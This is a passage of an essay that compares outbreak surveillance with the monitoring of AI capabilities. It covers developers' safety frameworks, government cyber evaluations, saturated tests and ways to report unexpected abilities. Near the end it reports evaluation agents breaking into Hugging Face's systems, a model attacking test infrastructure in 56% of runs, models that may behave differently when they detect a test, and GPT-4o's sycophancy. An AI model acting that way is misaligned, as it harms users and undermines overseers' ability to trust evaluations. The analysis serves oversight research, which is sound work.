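An AI testing programme that copied the Californian arrangement would need tests broad enough to detect when a model does something outside the listed categories, and a rule about who must then examine it.

### Why New York's system missed 49 outbreaks

New York City's health department began syndromic surveillance of emergency departments in November 2001, shortly after the anthrax attacks. Hospitals sent details of the previous day's visits, and a program sorted the patients' complaints into vomiting, diarrhoea, fever and respiratory illness. By 2004 the system covered 48 departments and about 90% of the city's emergency visits.

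*Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City* (Balter, Weiss and colleagues) reviewed every signal for vomiting or diarrhoea between 15 November 2001 and 15 August 2004. Of the 236 signals, 98 were citywide increases and 138 were local clusters around a hospital or postal area. About three-quarters of the citywide signals came during the annual outbreaks of norovirus and rotavirus. Another citywide signal, after the blackout of August 2003, probably reflected a real increase in illness. Investigators could not link any of the local clusters to an outbreak.

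Over the same period, the syndromic system detected none of the 49 gastrointestinal outbreaks that the department heard about in other ways and investigated.

The main reason is that few or no patients went to an emergency department in 36 of the outbreaks. In two others, many of the patients were visitors who had left the city before they fell ill. In the remaining 11, patients went to New York emergency departments, but some chose hospitals outside the system and others arrived over several days or weeks. In a few cases, hospital staff logged a whole group under a label such as "school incident", which the software could not assign to a syndrome.

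One of the missed outbreaks affected about 150 children at a school. Sixty-five of them went to the same emergency department, which was not part of the system, and a doctor there reported the outbreak that day. Balter and colleagues later obtained the hospital's records and ran them through the program. It flagged six cases of diarrhoea in the school's postal area, against an expected 0.2. The cluster was statistically very unusual, but it would have ranked only 25th among the 138 local clusters by number of excess cases, so staff would probably have ignored it.

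The program had weakened its signal by counting vomiting and diarrhoea separately and by mixing children with adults. When the researchers looked only at ages 5 to 17, the signals were stronger and continued into a second day, with 13 cases of vomiting in the postal area instead of the expected four.

Running these finer analyses every day could remedy this, but it would have raised the number of signals from about 86 a year to more than one a day. The researchers simulated it with four age groups and three combinations of symptoms, which produced an extra 296 signals a year. Staff had written up only 20 of the original 236 signals.

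Even a strong signal was hard to follow up, because most patients had gone home before anyone noticed it. In February 2004, emergency departments recorded 1,803 visits for vomiting over two days, when 1,487 were expected. The health department sent 20 specimen kits to five clinics and received specimens from ten children, but many of the specimens were unusable for some of the tests. A state laboratory tested five specimens for viruses and found norovirus in four. The results arrived on 24 March, more than five weeks after the signal, and by then outbreaks in schools and restaurants had suggested that norovirus was circulating. A better detection algorithm would not have fixed this failure of referral.

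The evaluation covers only stomach illness, and the system would have had a better chance of detecting a disease that sends most of its victims to hospital. All 49 outbreaks were found through other channels, so the study can't show how many outbreaks both methods missed.

Evidence from other places is similar, at least for contaminated water. *The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks* (Hyllestad, Amato and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 18 studies and found no conclusive evidence that syndromic surveillance detects these outbreaks early. Sensitivity was below 50% in the studies of past outbreaks that reported it. It was 4–14% for pharmacy sales in the San Francisco area, 6% and 21% for French prescription records in two outbreaks, and 40–50% for calls to a Swedish health line. The simulation studies reported figures above 70%. This difference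 is a reason for caution about simulated results in general, including Buckeridge's for anthrax.

### Where nonspecific signs have helped

According to Balter and colleagues, Milwaukee's health department learned of a 1993 parasite outbreak from two nonspecific signs, reports of widespread absenteeism and a surge in sales of antidiarrhoeal medicines. Laboratory surveillance was poorly suited to detecting the outbreak because the parasite was not notifiable, most people with mild diarrhoea did not see a doctor, and the standard laboratory examination for parasites did not include the specific test for this one.

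Milwaukee is therefore a success for the idea behind syndromic surveillance, but it is weaker evidence for automated systems, because people noticed the absences and the sales and told the health department. New York built its system partly because its water supply is unfiltered, but the city had no comparable outbreak to test it on.

Syndromic records had another use in the 2019 outbreak of lung injuries from vaping. Doctors at a children's hospital in Wisconsin told the state health department about several teenagers with severe lung damage, all of whom had vaped. CDC then searched emergency-department records for similar patients and found that visits had risen sharply from June. The cause was chemical, so no test for an infection could have identified it. The syndromic records helped show when the problem began and how fast it was growing, but investigators knew what to search for only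 because doctors had already described the illness.

Officials have also used syndromic systems at mass gatherings. Getsova and Rangelova describe one at the 2002 Winter Olympics in Utah, which compared patient numbers with those from earlier periods and treated values above the 95% confidence interval as a cause for concern. They do not report that it detected any outbreaks. New York's health department found a similar system reassuring during the 2004 Republican National Convention because it showed no citywide excess of people seeking emergency care. This reassurance has some value, but a system that misses most small outbreaks can only rule out large ones.

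Getsova and Rangelova report a lead of 2 to 14 days for syndromic surveillance, with an average of 5.75 days, but they did not pool the underlying studies, so these figures are only a rough guide. Results also vary greatly by disease and data source. One evaluation in their review reported a sensitivity of 100% for seasonal influenza and 0% for seasonal adenovirus. In another, emergency-department visits ran four weeks ahead of the laboratory benchmark for influenza, while children's visits for flu-like symptoms ran five weeks behind it. Analysts also know roughly what the arrival of seasonal influenza looks like, so a lead measured on it is weak evidence of how early syndromic surveillance would detect a disease that nobody has yet described.

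### China's system for unexplained pneumonia

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a system to find new respiratory diseases. Its case definition relies on symptoms and simple tests, as in syndromic surveillance, but doctors must report individual patients, as they do for notifiable diseases. To qualify, a patient must have an illness with no known cause, a fever of at least 38°C, signs of pneumonia on a chest scan, a low or normal white-cell count (or a low count of one type of white cell), and no improvement after three to five days of antimicrobial treatment.

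The system had some success detecting a disease it already targeted. In *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology, China*, Xiang, Havers and colleagues (2013) counted 1,016 reports from January 2004 to March 2013, including 39 cases of H5N1 bird flu, about nine in ten of the human cases confirmed in mainland China.

But doctors were reporting only a small fraction of the patients who qualified. In one study of six hospitals, 442 pneumonia patients met the definition in one year, more than two-fifths of the number the whole country reported in nine years. Reports rose above their minimum level only during known outbreaks. Doctors had little reason to report a patient, because they then had to collect specimens, help with an investigation and move the patient to an isolation ward, and in return they learned only whether the patient had SARS or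 H5N1.

The rules for negative results were also weak for a system meant to find new diseases. Laboratories had to test for H5N1 and SARS and, from late 2012, for the related Middle East respiratory syndrome. If tests ruled out H5N1 and SARS and doctors had no other diagnosis, officials recorded an isolated case as a disease of "other unknown cause" and investigated no further. Only linked cases could go on to the national centre. About three-quarters of the patients never received a clear diagnosis. Negative results had led to more testing in California, but in China they usually ended the inquiry.

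In 2013, after H7N9 appeared, officials let doctors report cases without the previously required approval from expert committees. The system received 1,118 reports in five weeks, more than in the previous nine years. Ninety-four of them, or 8%, were H7N9. Ninety per cent of the reports came from areas where officials had already confirmed the virus, although most of the population lived elsewhere. The extra cases soon strained laboratories and investigators, and officials brought back the old procedure.

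In *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, Xiang, Song and colleagues (2019) measured the underreporting directly. For three months in 2016, trained staff checked the records of every patient admitted with an acute respiratory infection to two hospitals in Anhui province. Of 2,619 patients, 335 met the definition of unexplained pneumonia, and the hospitals reported none of them to the national system. One doctor did report a patient to his supervisor, and the case went up through the hospital's experts to the local disease-control centre. The report went no further after the patient tested negative for influenza.

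The researchers then asked the doctors responsible why they had not reported each patient. In 76% of the interviews, the doctor did not know that the system existed. In 53% the doctor did not understand the case definition, and in 22% the doctor thought the patient did not meet it. At the general hospital, none of the 37 doctors interviewed had heard of the system, while at the infectious-disease hospital just over half had. National training had stopped in 2008, so younger doctors were much less likely to know about the system.

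Better training alone would have led doctors to report more patients than laboratories could test. The researchers estimate that if every hospital in China had reported every patient who met the definition, the total would have reached hundreds of thousands a year. The system could handle its workload only because most doctors ignored it. Of the 311 patients the researchers tested, 18 had seasonal influenza and none had bird flu.

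Xiang, Song and colleagues suggest narrowing the definition to patients with relevant recent exposures, such as contact with animals or with other sick people. In their interviews, 43% of patients reported at least one such exposure, so this rule would cut the workload by a little over half. It could also exclude the most important cases. Neither of the Californian children had a known exposure to pigs, which was one of the reasons CDC was worried.

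Many of these problems remain. For *Qualitative study on influencing factors in the surveillance and reporting of pneumonia* (2026), Qi, Wang and colleagues interviewed 40 doctors, hospital managers and disease-control staff in Chongqing and Jingzhou in 2024 and 2025. The main barriers were a case definition that was still too broad, complicated reporting procedures, and a lack of incentives and information technology.

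### What first raised the alarm over COVID-19

Hospital doctors had identified the COVID-19 outbreak and told local officials by 29 December 2019, according to a *Science* article by the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey, which appears in MedicalBrief's *‘Strong evidence’ of COVID-19’s origin in Wuhan live-animal market*. A widely cited early account had credited the detection to China's pneumonia system, which should have been first. Worobey found that the system seems to have been in active use only from 3 January.

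Doctors at two hospitals recognised the problem separately. On 18 December, Ai Fen, head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, saw a 65-year-old man whose pneumonia did not respond to antibiotics or influenza drugs. On 24 December, the hospital sent fluid from his lungs to Vision Medicals, a company that uses untargeted sequencing. Three days later the company told the hospital that he had a new coronavirus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A timeline of COVID-19's first weeks in Wuhan* (2021).

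At the other hospital, Zhang Jixian, the head of respiratory medicine, noticed unusual hazy patches on scans of a married couple's lungs. She insisted on scanning their son, who had no symptoms, and found the same patches. A worker from the city's Huanan market then arrived with a similar scan. Zhang reported all four cases to her managers, and the hospital informed the district's disease-control centre on 27 December. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* quotes her later explanation that three members of one family were unlikely to fall ill together unless the disease was infectious.

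By 29 December, Zhang's hospital had seen three more patients and learned of similar cases elsewhere, and it alerted city and provincial officials. The city's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals the next day.

Untargeted sequencing identified the virus quickly, but only after a doctor had chosen a puzzling patient. The result was also hard to interpret without clinical information. Another company, BGI Genomics, sequenced the virus from a different patient in late December, but a source there later told the news organisation Caixin that the company had not understood the significance of its result because it did not know that several people were ill with the virus.

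News of the outbreak then spread abroad through event-based surveillance. Someone leaked the city's first notice within 12 minutes, and Chinese journalists confirmed it was genuine. A user of ProMED, an American service that circulates reports of outbreaks, posted a translation of one of their articles. WHO's headquarters learned of the outbreak from that post on 31 December and told its office in China to ask the government to verify it. Even the director of China's national disease-control centre reportedly found out from online discussion of the notices.

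Searching the news does not seem to have given a much earlier warning. *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China* found 11 reports of pneumonia between October and December 2019, compared with 12 in the same months of 2018. One of the 11 described an unknown serious pneumonia in Hubei, Wuhan's province, in November. A further report, from 26 December, mentioned a suspected new coronavirus, but its publisher appears to have withdrawn it. Both look important in hindsight, but an analyst reading the November report at the time would have had little reason to single it out.

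ProMED's success is also unusual among event-based systems, at least those that rely on the number of reports. In *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022) tested two systems on seasonal influenza in 24 countries. The volume of reports revealed 73.5% of the outbreaks at some point, but only 9.2% within two weeks of the start. Seasonal influenza is a hard test in one respect, because it is rarely news. In Wuhan, the number of reports hardly mattered, because a single article about an unexplained pneumonia was enough to alert a reader who knew what it might mean.

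A syndromic system would probably have been too late as well. Worobey notes that Wuhan's hospitals were not overwhelmed with unexplained pneumonia at the end of December. The city's first public statement, on 31 December, reported 27 cases. Pneumonia is common in winter, and in a city of about 11 million people, those cases would have been well within the ordinary variation in most daily counts. The English systems that Colón-González and colleagues studied were unlikely to detect outbreaks of fewer than 1,000 people.

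The doctors still detected the virus late. The *Los Angeles Times* timeline puts the first human infection at around 18 November, 39 days before Zhang's hospital made its report. Worobey estimates that only about 7% of infections led to a hospital stay, so many people had probably had the disease before any doctor could have recognised it.

### How alert clinicians compare with both designs

*Identifying the outbreak signal of COVID-19* observes that most outbreaks of infectious disease start with clinicians noticing unusual patterns. The vaping injuries, the New York school outbreak and China's first H7N9 cluster all fit this description. *Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how an emergency doctor in Shanghai realised in February 2013 that two pneumonia patients were father and son. He alerted a senior colleague at 1:10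 in the morning, and by 2:30 the hospital had telephoned the local disease-control centre, whose staff began taking samples at 4:00. By mid-morning, tests for about seven known causes were negative. The hospital sent the samples to a specialist laboratory, which identified a new bird flu virus on 22 March.

The Shanghai doctor and Zhang Jixian both relied on a family connection between patients, which a daily count of complaints would not show. A doctor can also order another test straight away, as Zhang did for the couple's son, whereas New York's investigators had to look for patients who had already gone home. A doctor can recognise a pattern in three or four patients, far fewer than a statistical system needs.

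Clinicians have the advantage when a disease is severe and several patients reach the same hospital, but they do less well when it is mild. The Californian children had an illness that family doctors see many times each winter, and sentinel testing found the new virus without anyone suspecting one. In Milwaukee, many of the sick never saw a doctor.

Their speed also varies. Zhang and colleagues counted 6 days to the first hospital report for H7N9 and 20 for COVID-19. They started the COVID-19 count on 8 December, when they thought the first patient had entered hospital. Worobey later showed that this man had a dental problem on that date and developed COVID-19 about a week later. Correcting this would only move the report to day 18, because patients connected with the market were in another Wuhan hospital by 10 December. For more than two weeks, doctors in different hospitals each saw a few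 cases, and nobody connected them.

Nobody knows the sensitivity or positive predictive value of clinicians as an alarm system. Histories of outbreaks record the doctors who were right, but rarely those who reported a cluster that turned out to be nothing, or who saw the first cases of a new disease and sent the patients home. In the Anhui study, which gives some idea of how rarely doctors make reports under ordinary conditions, a doctor reported one patient out of 335.

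People who report a possible new disease can also be punished for it. After Ai Fen shared a laboratory report that wrongly identified SARS in one of the Wuhan patients, a senior hospital official rebuked her and told her not to discuss the cases with anyone. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, for passing the report to former classmates. The actual virus was a close relative of SARS, and Chinese news organisations realised from an image of the report that the city's notices might be important.

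## What would serve as a sentinel site for AI capabilities?

A good sentinel site for a disease is likely to see cases and has a stable case definition, a laboratory that can confirm suspected cases, and steady reporting. The nearest equivalent in AI is a team that gives every new model the same tests in one capability domain. Teams that test models' hacking skills come closest to meeting all four requirements, but models improve so quickly that the tests often become too easy within months.

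A "site" could also be a group of people who use AI, such as a software company or a profession, that observers watch closely for early effects. This kind of monitoring is much less developed.

### Which domains do developers and governments test?

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the domains they consider most dangerous. These frameworks usually set thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the same areas. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* adds research categories, without formal thresholds, for emerging capabilities.

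Anthropic (2026) logs changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its notes on the 2026 versions, up to version 3.3 in May, mention thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research and development. The Google DeepMind column below follows the September 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
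| AI research and self-improvement | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyber attacks | Assessed without a formal threshold (2025 policy) | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Threshold (2025 policy) | Research category | Threshold |
| Evading human control | Sabotage risk reports | Research category | Exploratory threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | Not listed | Threshold |

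Only two domains have a threshold on all three lists, and only Google DeepMind's list includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework in 2023 but dropped it in 2025. A company can therefore remove a domain from its list without any change in what models can do, much as a disease can stop being notifiable while people still catch it.

Governments test some of the same domains and a few others. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes work on cyber and autonomous systems, and also on human influence. In June 2026 it released a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks, in five languages and in text and speech. The test measures tendency rather than ability, and it has no obvious place on the developers' lists.

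In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Chinese model that the two governments examined together using ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI uses the same test, so results from different evaluators are at least roughly comparable, as they are when two laboratories run the same influenza test. American agencies also had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*), but outside monitors would learn little from results that stay classified.

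In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) compiled an extensive catalogue of risks for developers to use as a checklist. They warned readers not to treat it, or anything derived from it, as exhaustive.

### Cyber, from first test to confirmation

The UK AI Security Institute's basic cyber tests are short, self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how it turns the results into a trend. The institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long an expert needs, that the model completes with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025,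 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/*d*).

In November 2025, the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly 6 times a year. METR, a research non-profit, repeatedly measures time horizons on software tasks, and the institute calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results. The agreement is reassuring, but the two series measure related skills by related methods, so they could share the same errors.

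Two models then exceeded the trend. The longest task in the institute's set takes an expert 12 hours, which is 45 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon, or about five and a half doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, models would have reached that length in late 2027. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed five of the six.

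The institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into over many steps. Mythos Preview solved a 32-step range called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 solved it in 3 of 10, although ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The institute pointed out that this was not good evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network. A negative result from a long test may only mean that the model never reached the steps that test the capability in question.

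A developer has to decide when such results cross a threshold. A model meets OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra.

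*Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion by 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but its training data might have included the flaws in the test. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

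Much as in a sentinel network, a quick standard test is followed by a closer examination. The two unreported flaws are especially good evidence because the software's maintainers can check them without trusting OpenAI's tests.

Outside evaluators mostly agreed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% in evading detection. Astra did not succeed against Irregular's fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's experts saw it defeat a browser and an operating system that they also called hardened. The evaluators may have used different targets or given the model different amounts of time. OpenAI's case definition includes the term "hardened", which has no agreed measure, so the same model could count as a case for one evaluator and not for another.

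The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a harder range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could still be 78%, since a model with that rate would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time.

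The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team defended the network, and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Switching off the safeguards is reasonable in a test of ability, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. The missing defenders and the error are better reasons for caution in applying the results to real networks.

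The finding also reached people who could act on it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed the range's design, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations.

### Access, definitions and reporting

An evaluator can find an ability only in the models it receives. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, gave the institute a good chance of seeing the ability early. But its published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, and it expects to test other companies' models later. Some models never leave the company that built them. A model may also behave differently if it detects signs of a test.

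The case definitions are less stable. Anthropic has published eight versions of its policy since September 2023, four of them in 2026. In March 2025, it split its threshold for AI research into two levels. In April 2026, it clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to progress in AI capabilities rather than to researchers' productivity, and in May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic described the April change as minor, and the clearer wording is an improvement, but anyone comparing models across policy versions would have to reassess the older models under the new criteria.

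Some thresholds are also hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of these two levels, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, so that its safeguards did not depend on that judgement alone.

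OpenAI's definition may change too. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company began rewriting its framework after the summer's security incidents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that applies parts of the framework to Californian and European rules, so new wording could affect compliance as well as the continuity of the data.

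Sentinel clinics report every week, but AI evaluators mostly report when a company releases a model. Anthropic once promised evaluations every three months, completed one round three days late, and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows to about 1.6 times its starting length in three months and 2.4 times in six. The longer interval allows better tests, but capabilities grow more between them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for regular Risk Reports, with outside review of some.

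A schedule based on releases can also miss changes between them. Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, but only after Anthropic supplied a newer version of the model. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, when it launched always-on agents powered by Astra. The model was the same, but it may achieve things when running continuously that it does not achieve in shorter sessions. A sentinel programme would need to repeat its tests after such changes as well as after major releases.

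### When a test becomes too easy

A test saturates when models score so close to 100% that it can no longer tell them apart. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics test, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Constantin reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

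Harder tests may not last long either. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and two models solved it the first time the institute tested them on it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's head had expected the test to last much longer.

One remedy is to limit the model's resources. The institute allows 2.5 million tokens, or fragments of text, per short task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate a time horizon. But results under the limit understate what models can do. On the ranges, the institute allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably still improve beyond that. Monitors therefore need to measure with a low limit to follow the trend and with a high one to find out whether an ability exists.

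Evaluators can also record how long each solution takes and how much it costs. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but the median solution took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Success rates alone would not show that the newer model was nearly three times as fast.

Sooner or later, evaluators have to switch to a harder test and link its scores to the old ones, which requires running some of the same models on both. A simple statistical model shows how this works. Suppose a model of ability *a* passes a test of difficulty *b* with probability

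*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)),

so that ln[*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)] = *a* − *b*. In an invented example, one model scores 88% on the old test and 50% on the new one. These scores correspond to *a* − *b* of 2 and 0, so the new test is harder by 2 units. If a later model scores 73% on the new test, or 1 unit, its equivalent on the old test is 3 units, or about 95%. The evaluator can then continue the old series without running the old test.

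The method fails at scores of 0% and 100%, where the logarithm is infinite and the result shows only that the model is far below or far above the test's level. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy and the Astra models passed every completed attempt, so none of them can link that range to an easier one. Evaluators therefore need to introduce a harder test before the old one saturates, while some models still get middling scores on both. In another exercise, the AI Security Institute produced the kind of overlap that linking requires by running seven models a total of 122 times on an existing range and a new one, or about nine runs per model on each range.

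Scores on a rebuilt benchmark can also be hard to interpret, as ExploitBench shows. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39% on the rebuilt version and 100% on the original. The newer flaws may be harder, or Astra may have learned some of the older ones in training. Testing a model whose training ended before either set became public would help separate these explanations, because any gap in its scores would reflect only difficulty. The rebuilt version has only 20 flaws, so the margin of error on the new score could be about 20 percentage points either way.

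### An ability with no category

In California in 2009, the important result was influenza A of unknown subtype. The AI counterpart would be a success by a method nobody anticipated, which Zero Energy made possible. Earlier ranges contained a planted weakness, so a success mainly showed that the model could find it. Zero Energy had no planted weakness, and the models found routes its designers had not intended. Constantin reports that the models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Evaluators would have lost this information if they had recorded only whether the models succeeded.

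Other unplanned findings have become public in various ways. OpenAI is disclosing Astra's two unexpected flaws to the software's maintainers. The UK institute published an unplanned finding from its 122-run comparison as a technical incident report. Anthropic reported in the welfare chapter of its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that when two copies of the model talked freely, their conversations often drifted towards spiritual themes. This was a tendency rather than an ability, but a reader looking for new abilities would also be unlikely to check a chapter on another subject.

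An unexpected finding can also become a standard test. In July 2026, agents working on a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then designed tasks in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, and Astra never did. Medical laboratories similarly develop a specific test after a new virus is found.

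Discovery could depend less on luck if every evaluation report had a required field for stating whether the model did anything that the evaluation had no category for. Evaluators who saw nothing would have to write "nothing seen", so that readers could tell they had looked. Each positive entry would give the model version, its tools and token limit, and a record of what the model did.

The report also has to go to someone who will investigate it. A second evaluator could try to reproduce the behaviour within a fixed time, and the case would stay open until someone had identified the ability or several attempts had failed. China's pneumonia system shows the danger of closing a case merely because it matches nothing on the list. Evaluators can run the same model again if someone has kept that version, which is an advantage over New York's outbreak investigators, whose patients had gone home.

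Much of the referral route already exists in cyber security, where maintainers repair flaws and national agencies warn organisations. It is less clear who should receive a report of an unexpected skill in persuasion or laboratory work. Companies' internal channels may not help. In 2026 Anthropic gave employees a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations of its policy, but a surprising ability is not in itself a violation.

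The field could also attract too many reports. If one run in 100 produced an entry, an evaluator that did 10,000 runs a year would refer 100 cases. Requiring the original team to reproduce the behaviour once before referring it would remove many chance results with little extra work, but it would also exclude abilities that appear only occasionally.

### Watching places where people use AI

A place where people use AI is a better sentinel site for learning what a capability does outside a test. A good site would have early adopters, records from before they adopted AI, and results that others can check. Software maintenance meets these conditions well because maintainers keep dated records of the bugs they fix.

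Those records have begun to change. In November 2026, the head of the NCSC reported that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials saw such numbers as evidence of AI's effect, although experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. The number of repairs also depends on how many people search for vulnerabilities and how hard, so it measures activity as well as ability.

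Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The announcement came roughly two or three months after the rise began. The attackers mostly used existing hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Such incident reports show how widely attackers have adopted AI, but they are a poor way to discover what the most advanced models can do.

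AI developers may be better sentinel sites, since their employees use new models before anyone else. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot that places four outside organisations, including METR, inside the company. The assessors examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, and the protocols include discussions with employees. New abilities are not among the stated subjects, but the assessors could cover them by regularly asking employees which tasks the latest model can do that the previous one could not.

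## What would count as a symptom of an unexpected AI capability?

In AI monitoring, a symptom would be an observable sign whose cause cannot be determined from the sign alone, such as a rise in user complaints, a new cluster of uses, or unusual network traffic. A test score is not a symptom, because the evaluator already knows which ability the test measures.

AI companies have published detailed accounts of three episodes in which symptoms appeared before anyone understood them. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more flattering, which was a change in the model's behaviour. That August, technical faults made Claude's answers worse. Only the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's systems concerned capability, and it also concerned behaviour.

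### Where symptoms could appear

At least four kinds of data could contain symptoms. One comes from bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report security flaws.

| Stream | Who holds it | Likely delay | Baseline | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User complaints | The developer; public forums | Hours to days | Complaints per million conversations | Faults, price changes, press coverage |
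| Groups of similar uses | The developer | Days to weeks | Each group's share of recent conversations | Advertising, school terms, a new button in the app |
| Computing and network activity | The developer; its cloud provider | Minutes | Activity in earlier jobs of the same kind | Misconfigured software, a human intruder |
| Submissions to a journal or bug-bounty programme | Editors; programme managers | Days to months | Submissions and acceptances in the same season of earlier years | Deadlines, larger rewards, careless AI-written reports |

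Developers hold most of this data. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an incident can be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of other applications, so nobody sees all of them. They also cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer with good automatic monitoring would therefore still need to read the complaints it receives.

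A rise in submissions is hard to interpret without knowing how many were valid. Suppose a bug-bounty programme normally receives 100 reports a month and accepts 10. If reports rise to 200 and the programme still accepts 10, AI has probably made reports easier to write. If it accepts 20, people may have become better at finding flaws, although a larger reward could have the same effect.

### The update that users liked

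OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the problem.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model before release reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had no measurement to weigh against the trial results. It released the update because the trial users had responded well.

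User ratings were a poor guide because people tend to approve of agreeable answers, so sycophancy can raise the ratings. OpenAI had also started using these ratings to train the model, which it believes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

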